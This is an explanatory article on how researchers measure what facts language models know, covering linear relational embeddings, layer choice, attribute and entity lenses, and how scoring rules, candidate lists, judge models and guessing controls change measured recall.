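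The usual account of recall has three steps. Early and middle layers add attributes of the subject to its last token, the wording of the relation reaches the final token, and attention then carries the requested attribute from the subject to the final token. In 68% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the final token had the model's eventual answer as its top word. The account does not fully explain the other 32%. It also describes only successful recall, since the experiment left out every prompt that the model got wrong.

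Part of the answer can come from the relation alone. Attention runs in parallel units called heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) reports that some heads draw on the relation's wording and largely ignore the subject. These heads raise the scores of many answers of the right type, which helps explain why wrong but plausible answers rank so high. The effect may be weaker in larger models, according to the paper's preliminary results.

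If the usual account is right, the answer is often present in the subject's hidden state well before it reaches the final token, but the model's final step cannot read it from that state. For cases where attention extracted the answer, Geva and colleagues decoded the subject's hidden state directly and found that the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, out of some 50,000 tokens.

### Deriving a linear readout

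*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to translate the subject's hidden state into an answer. For example, a model should complete "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet". Let s be the hidden state of the subject's last token after some middle layer, and let o be the hidden state of the prompt's last token after the final layer, from which the model predicts "trumpet". The layers in between compute o from s and the rest of the prompt, c, so o = F(s, c).

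F is a very complicated function, but close to any one point s₀ a smooth function nearly coincides with its tangent. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + J(s₀)(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of all the derivatives of F with respect to s. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in o changes when one number in s changes. Both vectors have 4,096 numbers in GPT-J, so J has nearly 17 million entries. Multiplying out the brackets gives a matrix and an offset:

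F(s, c) ≈ W s + b, where W = J(s₀) and b = F(s₀, c) − J(s₀) s₀

A tangent taken at Miles Davis might fit other trumpeters and fail for guitarists. Hernandez and colleagues therefore compute it at eight subjects of the same relation and average the results:

W = mean of J(sᵢ)

b = mean of [F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − J(sᵢ) sᵢ]

Averaging works if the errors in the straight-line approximation and in its slope cancel out across the subjects. Each of the eight prompts begins with the other seven as completed examples, which makes the model more likely to reply with an instrument than with another plausible word.

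The averaged slope turned out to be too shallow. When Hernandez and colleagues moved from one athlete's hidden state to another's, the output changed about 2.5 times as much as W predicted. For countries and their capitals it changed 4.2 times as much. They link the problem to layer normalisation, an operation that rescales vectors inside the network, and correct for it with a scale factor β:

LRE(s) = β W s + b

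The result is a linear relational embedding, or LRE. They use one β for all of a model's relations, 2.25 in the case of GPT-J. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, give a helpful way to think about it. Part of the output is the same for every subject, and without scaling, this shared part dominates and the LRE returns much the same object each time. A larger β gives more weight to what is particular to the subject. (In their version β also multiplies the Jacobian term inside the offset.)

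An LRE has less opportunity than an optimised prompt to learn the answers itself, because its matrix comes from the model's derivatives at eight examples and the experimenter tunes only β and the layer.

Experiments on small models give some reason to expect a linear map to work. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained such models under controlled conditions and found that each subject's vector came to encode the sum of its attributes' vectors. A separate linear map for each relation could read out the right attribute almost perfectly, provided the model had enough capacity.

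### What faithfulness measures

Hernandez and colleagues judge an LRE by its faithfulness, the share of new subjects for which it gives the same top token as the full model. If D is the model's final step, which gives every token a score, the LRE is faithful for a subject when:

top token of D(LRE(s)) = top token of D(F(s, c))

This definition doesn't require the answer to be true. In their main tests, they kept only facts that GPT-J answered correctly, judging by the first token of the answer, so the model's answer was also the true one. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B whether sentences expressed an opinion or a fact. The model scored slightly below the baseline of always choosing the more common class, yet a linear readout could reproduce many of its answers, including wrong ones.

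*Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) warns that faithfulness also rises when the model and the linear map both keep returning the same default token for a relation. Results for different values of β give a rough idea of the size of this effect. At β = 0, the subject drops out of the formula and every subject gets the same answer, but faithfulness in GPT-J still averaged 17% over 47 relations, compared with 59% at β = 2.25.

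Faithfulness varied widely around that average. It was 98% for the comparative forms of adjectives, 92% for countries' largest cities and 88% for their capitals. It was 36% for the countries where landmarks are, 21% for the location of company headquarters, 7% for people's fathers and 6% for company CEOs. Almost half of the relations exceeded 60%.

### The choice of layer

An LRE for the sport an athlete plays works well in GPT-J when it is applied to the model's representation of the athlete's name at any layer from about 7 to 17. Its faithfulness collapses at later layers. An experimenter who tried only those later layers could have concluded that the model did not connect Lionel Messi with football.

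Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the later layers overwrite the subject's attributes with information about the next word. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the word after the name is "plays", which isn't specific to football. They tested this by removing the relation's wording, so that the prompt read "LeBron James basketball", "Roger Federer tennis", "Lionel Messi". The word after the name was then the sport itself, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers. This fits their explanation, but some improvement was bound to occur because the subject's last token was now also the prompt's last token, where a late hidden state is already close to the output.

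A related method shows the same switch in a newer model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) averages the Jacobian over a thousand general prompts, and over the effects on the current token and all later ones. The resulting "Jacobian lens" is not specific to one relation, and it lists the words that a hidden state makes the model likely to produce, now or later. Its readings were mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. In an example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, they turned into predictions of the next token in the last few layers.

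No single layer works best for every relation. The layers that Hernandez and colleagues selected for GPT-J ranged from the input embeddings, for the gender associated with a first name, to layer 11, for the past tense of verbs. Valer and colleagues found a similar spread for properties of whole sentences. In Llama-3.1, a readout could identify a sentence's language or tense in the early layers, but it identified truth and subjectivity best in the middle layers.

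Wording affected these readouts less than the layer did. Hernandez and colleagues computed LREs for capital cities from four phrasings and got faithfulness between 84% and 87%. Three phrasings for people's occupations gave 41% to 46%. Valer and colleagues saw more variation in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. When they asked it whether sentences were true, the readout's agreement with the model changed considerably depending on whether the permitted answers were True and False, Valid and Invalid, or Yes and No, especially in the earlier layers. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such effect, but asking it in Italian which language a sentence was in lowered agreement by 6.7 points.

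### The form of the readout

Even at a good layer, the result depends on how the experimenter turns the hidden state into an answer. Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with three simpler readouts. Each applies the model's final step to the subject's hidden state s, either changed or unchanged.

| Readout | Vector that goes into the final step | Source of its numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | s | Nothing to estimate |
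| Translation | s + b | Average of o − s over eight examples |
| Linear regression | A s + b | Best fit to s and o in eight examples |
| LRE | β W s + b | Jacobians at eight examples |

The logit lens, the direct decoding that Geva and colleagues used, assumes that a middle layer represents words in the same way as the last layer. Translation allows for a constant shift between the two layers' representations, as in older work on word vectors, where Paris − France + Spain is close to Madrid.

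The LRE was the most faithful of the four methods for every type of relation. Regression can express the same maps, so its lower score must come from how it estimates them. Eight pairs of vectors leave most of the matrix's 17 million entries undetermined, whereas each Jacobian gives a value for every entry. An LRE that read the subject's input embedding, before any layer had processed it, also did much worse, so the answers do not come simply from the spelling of the names.

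A readout trained on far more examples can outperform the LRE. Valer and colleagues trained a linear probe on thousands of sentences to reproduce the probabilities a model gave to a few permitted answers. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For sentence tense in Gemma-2, the probe scored 0.95 and the LRE 0.48. For sentence truth, the two were nearly equal, at 0.90 and 0.92. Part of the gap on tense may come from the different prompts the two methods required. Still, the probe's success means that another kind of linear readout may work even when an LRE does poorly.

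This evidence concerns questions with only a few possible answers. This kind of probe would be much harder to train to identify CEOs, since nearly every company has a different one and the training examples provide no information about names that aren't among them.

### Known facts that the readout misses

GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of 69 companies in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, and about 90 of 298 when the prompt includes eight solved examples. No linear method they tried exceeded 6% faithfulness on this relation at any layer. At that rate, someone who saw only the readout would credit the model with about four of the 69. Results were similar for people's mothers (14%) and fathers (7%), although GPT-J names roughly 200 of each.

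Hernandez and colleagues point out that the relations with the worst results tend to have people or companies as answers. There may be too many possible names for one layer to encode linearly, so the model may have to compute the answer over several layers. The subject's hidden state could then contain the information in a form that no single matrix can decode.

A second test supports the idea that even these hidden states have some usable linear structure. Hernandez and colleagues inverted the LRE to calculate what to add to a subject's hidden state to change the answer, say from Miles Davis's trumpet to a guitar, then made the change and ran the rest of the network. They call the share of edits that produce the intended answer "causality". It averaged 81% over all relations and was still 31% for CEOs. This shows that the 6% figure understates the linear structure the network can use in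 that hidden state, though it doesn't recover the missing facts, because an edit can succeed even when the original answer can't be read.

The second case is a relation on which LREs usually work well. Rohweder and colleagues chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo-3-7B, a model with openly published training data, names both cities correctly for all 22. Their LRE for capitals recovered 12 of the 22, and their LRE for largest cities also recovered 12. In some failures, the readout repeated the country's name, as it did for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam. It gave Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland. Other failures were meaningless tokens.

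The readout got the capital right for seven of the nine countries from the original dataset, but for only five of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues had added, which are rarer in text. They had chosen β partly by looking at an earlier version of the same test, which would tend to raise the readout's score. It still failed on 10 questions that the model had already answered, and the favorable choice of β makes those failures stronger evidence that a readout can miss a fact the model has.

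Some of what the readout misses may lie at other tokens, or in components that the hidden state has already added together. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, compared several places to read from, though their task was to identify the relation in a passage and not to recover an object. Just before the model produced the second of two names, they trained a linear probe to tell which of five relations connected them. Guessing would score 20%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the probe scored:

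- 91.1% from the contributions of the attention heads, kept separate;
- 86.8% from the full hidden state at the same point;
- 64.6% from the heads' contributions that came from the first name's last token;
- 59.9% from the sum of those contributions.

Three smaller models had similar scores, with the first and last two in the same order. As expected, the first name carries limited information about the relation, since the rest of the passage expresses it. The gain from keeping the heads separate is more relevant to factual recall, because it shows that a probe can do worse on a hidden state than on the parts that went into it. The probe's success also depended on the relation. In a harder test with 16 relations, its F1 score was 0.99 for a star's constellation and 0.40 for "part of".

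### True answers behind false ones

Hidden states can also reveal facts that are missing from the model's output. Hernandez and colleagues apply a linear relational embedding (LRE) to hidden states anywhere in a prompt and decode the result into words. They call this tool the attribute lens. On the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", a lens for sports returns basketball and a lens for universities returns Princeton. Both are correct for the American senator, though the prompt mentions neither.

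To see whether the lens could find a true answer when the model was about to give a false one, they gave GPT-J two sets of 11,891 misleading prompts. Each prompt in the first set stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", and then asked the model to complete the sentence a third time. Each prompt in the second set stated the falsehood once and included an instruction to repeat it exactly. GPT-J would have answered correctly every time without the misleading text. They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, here England, and recorded how often the true answer ranked first, in the top two or in the top three.

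| Prompts and readout | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood, model's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood, attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Instruction to repeat, model's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Instruction to repeat, attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The gap between 2% for the output and 54% for the lens is partly a product of the design, because the bait was meant to push the true answer out of first place. A fairer comparison gives the output a second guess, since its first is usually the planted falsehood. The lens still does much better, by 54% to 33% on the repeated falsehoods and by 63% to 17% on the instructions. Guessing common answers doesn't seem to explain most of the lens's success, because an LRE that ignored the subject averaged only 17% faithfulness, though over a different mix of facts.

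GPT-J would have given all of these answers to an ordinary question without the bait, but the lens failed to rank 37% to 46% of them first. Prompts and internal readouts each recover facts that the other misses, so combining them gives a higher lower bound on how many facts the model contains than either does alone.

It is unclear how specific a recovered fact is. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's linear map to the subjects of all the other relations. Many maps worked on relations they were not built for, some with an accuracy above 70%. For example, the map from capital cities to their countries and the map from foods to their countries both seemed to extract a general property, the country associated with a thing. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives,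 most likely because "strongest" and "strong" begin with the same token.

A correct reading may therefore show only that the hidden state links the subject with the answer in some way. We would expect a readout that picks up an associated city, regardless of the relation, to give Paris as the capital of Morocco. A reading can also be correct just because the answer is common for that relation. Christ and colleagues trained compressed versions of these maps on true objects. Across 79 relations, the maps got 42% of new examples right, compared with 30% for always naming a relation's most common answer.

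Rohweder and colleagues used countries whose capital is not the largest city, which allows a stricter test. They split each LRE into its offset and its subject-dependent part, and combined the offset for capitals with the subject-dependent part for largest cities. The hybrid still produced 12 correct capitals, while the offset alone produced none. So the matrix for one relation can serve another, as Christ and colleagues' results would suggest, but the hidden state must have contained information that distinguished those 12 capitals from the larger cities.

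### Which facts are readable

If a relation's LRE mostly extracts what a subject already brings to mind, it should be possible to predict how well the LRE will work without mentioning the relation at all. Rohweder and colleagues do this with what they call the entity lens. They put the subject into the neutral prompt "[S] is known for" and compute Jacobians for eight or so other entities of the same type, such as other countries. They then decode one of two vectors:

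contrastive lens = mean of J(sᵢ)(s − sᵢ)

non-contrastive lens = mean of J(sᵢ) s

Both formulas drop the offset. Without it, β has no effect on the ranking, so they drop β too. The contrastive version subtracts the other entities to highlight what distinguishes the subject. For Russia, that might be "vodka" or "Kremlin" rather than "Europe".

For each of 28 relations, Rohweder and colleagues recorded how highly the lens at layer 17 ranked the answer that OLMo-3-7B gave when asked directly, and took the median over the subjects. The relations' scores on the contrastive lens had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of their LREs, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject, and it did not fall when they controlled for how common the answers were or how many subjects shared each answer. The non-contrastive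 lens gave a similar correlation of 0.77.

Their explanation is that an LRE works when the answer is salient, meaning it is among the things the subject's hidden state readily evokes. To check this, they had the model write freely about each subject and counted how often the right answer appeared. A city's country appeared 96% of the time and a person's father 11%. These rates also partly predicted when the lens would rank the right answer among its top five.

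The correlation of 0.74 makes the result look more solid than it is. In six other models the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69, and in Qwen3 8B the plain logit lens predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens did. The correlation also depends heavily on the neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, it was 0.34 with "[S] is known for", 0.24 with "[S] is" and 0.73 with "Entity: [S] is known for". Even a couple of faulty relations can change the correlation substantially. For two relations with years as answers, the first token was a bare space, which made the LREs look perfectly faithful. If Rohweder and colleagues had not corrected this, the correlation for OLMo would have been 0.42.

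The choice of comparison entities can hide an answer. For people whose native language is French, the contrastive lens gave the word "French" a median rank of 47th when the comparison group contained no French speakers. When all eight members spoke French, the median rank was 665th, because subtracting the group removed what its members had in common with the subject. The non-contrastive lens ranked the word between 55th and 82nd throughout.

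The lens is also much worse at predicting which individual facts will be readable. Within a relation, the correlation between a fact's rank in the lens and its rank in the LRE had a median of only 0.24, and for some relations it was negative. One reason is mistaken identity, as with the actor Rolf Thommessen. The lens brought up part of the word "whistleblower" for him, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. When a readout fails for such a subject, the model may have identified the wrong entity rather than lacking the fact about the right one.

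Salience presumably depends on the model's training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 relations appeared together in the training text of OLMo models. The logarithm of that count correlated at 0.82 with causality, the success rate of edits made with an LRE. Counts of the subject alone and the object alone were weaker predictors, at 0.66 and 0.59. They preferred causality to faithfulness because a model early in training often repeats one token, which inflates faithfulness.

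Average causality exceeded 90% for relations whose pairs had appeared together an average of at least 1,097 times for GPT-J, 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for the smaller OLMo-1B. (The paper's abstract swaps the GPT-J and OLMo-7B figures.) The threshold held at every stage of training, so the number of exposures seems to matter more than when they occur. Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in OLMo-3, where the co-occurrence count correlated with faithfulness at 0.46. The two results come from different models and measures, so they need not conflict.

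The training checkpoints show both kinds of mismatch. At one stage, edits worked for 65% of foods and their countries of origin, while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Further training closed the gap. For stars and their constellations, OLMo-7B answered 84% of the questions correctly when given a few examples, but edits worked only 44% of the time. The average star and constellation pair had appeared together only 21 times in the training text. A linear readout is thus most likely to miss a known fact when the fact is rare, which is also when an experimenter has most reason to wonder whether the model knows it.

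## How scoring rules and thresholds change measured recall

Even with the prompt and readout position fixed, an experimenter has to decide when an answer counts as recovered. A loose scoring rule captures more of the facts a model knows because it accepts weaker evidence of them. It also counts more guesses, and a score inflated by guesses may no longer be a lower bound on how much the model knows.

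### Rank and probability

In an invented example with ten facts, the model gives each fact's gold answer a probability and a rank among all the words in its vocabulary.

| Fact | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 40 |
| Probability | .82 | .61 | .44 | .30 | .28 | .21 | .12 | .05 | .01 | .002 |

If only the top answer counts, recall is 40%. It rises to 70% if the gold answer can be in the top three, and to 80% if it can be in the top ten. If the gold answer must instead have a probability above a cutoff, recall is 20% with a cutoff of .5 and 70% with a cutoff of .1.

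Rank and probability are connected because the probabilities sum to one. At most 1/p answers can have a probability of p or more, so an answer with probability p can rank no lower than 1/p, and one with a probability above .5 must come first. But an answer can also come first with a tiny probability if all the others are less likely. When Petroni and colleagues asked BERT-large what Hamburg Airport is named after, its top answer was "Hess", with a log probability of −7.0, or about one chance in a thousand if the logarithms are natural. "Hamburg" came fourth with −7.5. A cutoff of .5 excludes top answers with such low probabilities, but in the example it also excludes C and D.

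Petroni and colleagues also reported results for the top ten and top hundred, partly because another program could learn to use a correct answer that ranks high but not first. A high rank is stronger evidence for some relations than for others. There are only seven continents, so a model that identified only that the blank calls for a continent could pass a top-ten test for every place. The same caution applies to hidden states, where the attribute lens's success on repeated falsehoods rose from 54% to 71% when the true answer counted anywhere in the top three.

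### Common answers

The majority-answer baseline, which always names a relation's most common object, scores 22.0% on LAMA's T-REx facts. In an extreme case reported in *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), 72% of the gold answers in LAMA's relation between places and continents are Antarctica, because the data include many small islands.

The stricter score that Jiang and colleagues reported gives every distinct answer the same weight. If a relation has d distinct answers, and a(y) is the accuracy on facts whose gold answer is y, then:

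accuracy per answer = [a(y₁) + a(y₂) + … + a(y_d)] / d

If accuracy is averaged over the d distinct answers instead of over facts, a model that always names the same object scores 1/d, because it gets 100% on that answer and 0% on the rest. For example, if all seven continents occurred among the answers, always saying "Antarctica" would score 72% averaged over facts and 14% averaged over answers. Across LAMA's relations, averaging over answers lowers the majority-answer baseline from 22.0% to 2.2%.

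BERT-base's score drops much less than the baseline's, from 31.1% to 22.8%, so its lead grows from 9 points to almost 21. The stricter score is better evidence that BERT distinguishes between subjects. But this score gives an answer that occurs only once as much weight as one that occurs hundreds of times, so a single lucky guess can have a large effect.

### Candidate lists

An experimenter can have the model rank a list of possible answers instead of its whole vocabulary. Wiland and colleagues' test, BEAR, inserts each candidate into a template and compares the resulting sentences. For a model that reads from left to right, a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. In the paper's illustration, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, higher than the versions with Bandar Seri Begawan (−7.1), Thimphu (−8.4) and Buenos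 Aires (−9.8). For models like BERT, the test approximates this score by masking the tokens in turn.

BEAR has 7,731 facts in 60 relations. Most relations have between 5 and 25 candidate answers, and each candidate is correct equally often, so a model that always gives the same answer does no better than random choice, which scores 4.7%. Wiland and colleagues also removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as the Apple Watch. The smallest GPT-2 scored 13.5%, BERT-base 18.4% and Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters 66.9%.

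A candidate list can recover facts that a vocabulary-wide ranking misses, because it excludes words of the wrong type. But it also shows the model the answer. A model that only associates Uganda with Africa could pick Kampala from the four cities above by elimination, so 4.7% underestimates how often a model with partial knowledge would guess right.

The meaning of a rank also depends on the length of the list. In *Cosine Similarity as Logits?*, Jinno, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested the open model OPT-1.3B on three collections of facts with single-token answers. The table gives their results for LAMA-style ranking, with the score expected from a random order in brackets.

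| Collection | Candidates | First | Top ten | Top hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR | 4,948 | 6% (0.02%) | 16% (0.2%) | 32% (2%) |
| FB15k-237 | 254 | 27% (0.4%) | 62% (4%) | 97% (39%) |
| YAGO3-10 | 90 | 49% (1%) | 83% (11%) | – |

The 97% is weaker evidence of nearly complete knowledge than it appears, because a random order would achieve 39%, and a model that recognised only the type of answer required would do better than that. The 32% on WN18RR is lower, but it is sixteen times what chance would produce. Llama 3 8B ranked the right answer first in only 1% of cases on WN18RR but placed it in the top ten in 30% and the top hundred in 66%, so the 1% seriously understates what the model knows.

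BEAR becomes impractical with long lists because the model must process every question with every candidate. Jinno and colleagues estimated that running it on all of WN18RR, with 93,003 questions and roughly 41,000 candidates, would take about 330 days even with the smallest GPT-2. Their own test, DEER, took 16 minutes because the model processes each question and each candidate only once. DEER prompts the model to sum up each candidate in one word and keeps the last hidden state instead of the word. It then takes a hidden state for each question, presented after eight solved examples, and ranks the candidates by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction.

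DEER's ranks had a correlation of 0.80 with LAMA-style ranks on a logarithmic scale for OPT-6.7B, but only 0.50 for OPT-125M. Some agreement was inevitable, because both methods started from the same hidden state for the question. For OPT-6.7B, DEER ranked the correct answer first 9% of the time, compared with 22% for LAMA-style ranking, although both placed it in the top hundred 55% of the time. DEER may also sometimes overstate recall, because its prompts can include a description of each candidate, such as a deer's "solid deciduous antlers", which might make a match possible even if the model hadn't stored the fact.

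### First tokens and whole names

Petroni and colleagues limited LAMA to single-token answers because generating longer names requires further settings, such as how to correct for length, which could obscure what the model knows. This limit excludes many facts, so a LAMA score doesn't measure whether the model knows them. Wiland and colleagues found that BERT's case-sensitive version splits 32% of country names into several tokens, and that RoBERTa, a similar model, splits 88%. On average, 63% of the facts in a LAMA relation would be excluded for RoBERTa-base.

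Hernandez and colleagues' LRE dataset includes names longer than one token, but the usual rule scores only the first token. Rohweder and colleagues calculated the share of each relation's distinct answers that have the same first token as another answer. This share exceeds 25% in 6 of the 47 relations. It reaches 61% for people's mothers, 58% for their fathers and 45% for universities, where 29 of the 69 answers begin with "University". OLMo-3-7B produced "University" as the first token for 54 of 91 people. The rule counts this as correct for anyone whose university's name begins with that word, even if the model would have gone on to name the wrong university.

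Scoring the whole name fixes this but biases the score against longer names. The probability of a name is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives every token of a name a probability of .8, a three-token name gets .51 and a four-token name gets .41. A cutoff of .5 would accept the first and reject the second, even though the probability per token is the same.

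Averaging the tokens' log probabilities has the opposite problem, because it can favor words that split into several tokens. Wiland and colleagues illustrate this with "gift", a single token, and "souvenir", which splits into "so", "uven" and "ir". Once a model has produced the first two pieces, the last is almost certain, so it raises the average without providing any evidence for the word. With invented log probabilities of −3 for "gift" and −6, −1 and −0.1 for the pieces of "souvenir", "gift" has the higher sum (−3 to −7.1), but "souvenir" has the higher average (−2.4 to −3). Models scored lower on BEAR with averages, and Wiland and colleagues recommend sums.

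Sums may still favour short names. Jinno and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between the length of the correct name and its rank in BEAR, so longer names tended to rank lower. (The paper's introduction gives 0.48, but 0.61 fits the reported significance level.) DEER showed no such correlation. The correlation alone doesn't prove that BEAR is biased, because long names may belong to more obscure things. But the contrast with DEER makes bias a likely explanation.

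### Matching an answer to the gold answer

Exact string matching can reject a correct answer. BERT ranked "Labour" first for the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, but the gold answer was "Labor", which it ranked fifth. Different spellings can also split the probability of a correct answer. For the position held by Pope Clement VII, BERT assigned log probabilities of −2.4 to "cardinal", −2.5 to "Pope" and −2.6 to "pope". Adding the probabilities of the two spellings would have put the correct answer first.

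Many questions also have several correct answers. Wiland and colleagues criticise LAMA for counting Denmark as an error when the question asks for a neighbour of Germany and the gold answer is Poland. Petroni and colleagues had in fact removed the other valid answers listed in their data before ranking the candidates, but Jiang and colleagues accepted only one gold answer per fact. Removing alternatives also helps only if the data list them. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) reports that some of its lists of accepted answers turned out to be incomplete when many models kept giving the same valid synonym.

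Researchers now often ask a second language model to judge whether a written reply matches the gold answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) uses such a judge because string matching accepts some wrong replies and rejects some correct ones, such as "the FBI" when the gold answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation". The judge's instructions are therefore part of the scoring rule. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) allows a reply to be more specific than the gold answer, so "Labrador" matches "dog". It also allows a reply to include additional possible answers, as long as it covers everything in the gold answer. Taken literally, this would give a model credit for naming five cities if one of them was correct.

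Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, graded written answers by majority vote of three judge models. The grades matched those of human annotators on 95.3% of 200 sampled responses. That agreement is good enough for many comparisons, but small error rates matter more when recall is low. If a model gets 20% of questions right and the judges accept 5% of its wrong answers, measured recall rises to 24%.

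*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* never counts an unreadable multiple-choice response as wrong. If the scoring program can't read a response, a judge model tries to interpret it, and if that fails too, the benchmark excludes the response from the total. This avoids confusing bad formatting with ignorance, but the score then covers only the readable responses. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 10 responses are unreadable, its score rises from 60% to 67%. Assuming none of the correct responses were guesses, the model knows at least 60% of the 100 answers, but it may not know 67%.

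### Open questions and multiple choice

Liu and colleagues rewrote 11,842 exam questions in four formats, with three paraphrases in each, and counted a format as solved if the model got at least two of the three right. GLM4-9B, an open model, solved:

- 62.6% as true-or-false statements;
- 47.7% as multiple choice;
- 26.6% as open questions;
- 24.8% as sentences with a blank to fill in.

It solved 76.7% in at least one format and 12.1% in all four. The 76.7% may look like the best lower bound on the model's knowledge, but guessing could account for much of it. Someone who flips a coin for each true-or-false statement will get at least two out of three right half the time. With four options, random choice solves the multiple-choice version 16% of the time. Together, these two formats would give a model with no knowledge a score of about 58%, assuming that its guesses were independent. (Some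 of the exams have more than four options, which would lower this figure a little.)

The 26.6% on open questions is much harder to reach by guessing, so it is the better lower bound on what the model knows, although it surely misses facts that the model could recognise. Some of the differences between formats may come from the rewriting, since human annotators judged that 8% of a sample of rewritten questions didn't preserve the answer. Further training on multiple-choice questions alone raised GLM4-9B's multiple-choice score to 53.2% but didn't change its score on open questions.

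### Setting a threshold with known falsehoods

To choose a threshold, an experimenter needs to know how often a rule credits the model with facts that it does not know. Let κ be the share of tested facts that the model knows, s the rule's sensitivity (the chance that it succeeds on a known fact) and g the chance that it succeeds on an unknown one. Measured recall r is then:

r = κs + (1 − κ)g

Since s cannot exceed one, r is at most κ + (1 − κ)g. Rearranging gives a lower bound that allows for guesses:

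κ ≥ (r − g) / (1 − g)

The bound falls as g rises, so overestimating the rate of guessing is safe and underestimating it is not.

Suppose the percentages from the invented example also held in a large test, and a control showed false success rates of 5% at rank one, 30% in the top three and 75% in the top ten. Measured recall under the three rules would be 40%, 70% and 80%, but the lower bounds would be 37%, 57% and 20%. Accepting the top three answers instead of only the first would be worthwhile, since it would add many more known facts than guesses. Extending the rule to the top ten would make the bound much weaker.

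There are several ways to estimate g, each with a weakness:

- **Wrong subjects.** The experimenter asks about one subject and checks for another's answer, such as Miles Davis's instrument in reply to a question about a guitarist. If the model knows that the guitarist plays the guitar, "guitar" takes first place and pushes "trumpet" down, so this control can underestimate guessing.
- **Shuffled answers.** Reassigning the gold answers at random within a relation does the same for all its facts at once and keeps common answers common. Always saying "Antarctica" scores 72% before and after the shuffle, so the control exposes it. Some shuffled pairs will be true by accident. Keeping them counts some real knowledge as guessing, which errs on the safe side.
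- **Invented entities.** A model can't have learned facts about a person or an organism that doesn't exist, and it has no stored answer to get in the way. But a made-up name may offer different clues from a real one.

The experimenter can then choose the threshold that gives the highest bound on one set of facts and apply it to another.

Yin and colleagues ran a control on false facts, which lets us apply the formula to LLaMA2. The last column uses the success rate on counterfactual answers as g.

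| Method | True facts | Counterfactual answers | Adjusted bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question, one wording | 34.4% | 1.3% | 34% |
| Question, any wording | 54.8% | 3.3% | 53% |
| Question with solved examples, any wording | 67.0% | 9.3% | 64% |
| Searched prompt | 71.4% | 3.4% | 70% |
| Judging a statement, any wording | 44.2% | 36.5% | 12% |

The adjustment barely changes most of the scores for questions but removes nearly three quarters of the score for judging statements. On ALCUNA, a collection of made-up biological facts, LLaMA2 accepted 30.5% of the statements but produced none of the answers when asked ordinary questions. The adjusted bounds are approximate because the false facts came from different collections and a counterfactual answer competes with the true one.

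Dong, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models*, build this kind of comparison into the score itself. For a subject s, relation r and object o, their measure, KaRR, is the geometric mean of two ratios:

KaRR = √[ P(o | s, r) / P(o | r) × P(o | s, r) / P(o | s) ]

P(o | r) is the probability of the object averaged over many subjects, and P(o | s) is its probability averaged over many relations. The first ratio measures how much naming Shakespeare raises the probability of the object when the question is about a job, and the second measures how much asking about a job raises it when the subject is Shakespeare. Each probability is summed over different names for the object, such as "playwright" and "dramatist", so the model isn't penalized for using a synonym.

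Using the first ratio alone would change the results for some of the invented facts. Fact D's answer has a probability of .30 and ranks first, but if its average probability across subjects were also .30, naming the right subject would have made no difference. Fact J's answer has a probability of only .002, but if its average were .0001, naming the right subject would have made it 20 times as likely.

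Dong and colleagues compared several measures with human assessments of the models, using 410 facts. KaRR had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the human assessments, compared with 0.17 for LAMA's top answer and 0.08 for its top ten. Only KaRR's correlation was statistically significant. This suggests that scoring the top ten answers instead of only the top one doesn't bring a score closer to human judgement, though the test was too small to settle it.

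### Baselines for a search

Trying many layers, prompts or thresholds and reporting the best result also raises the rate of false success. Rohweder and colleagues tried six layers and six values of the scale factor β for each LRE, and chose among the 36 combinations using the same subjects on which they reported results. They acknowledge that the resulting faithfulness is an in-sample estimate. Their smallest relations have 19 to 24 examples.

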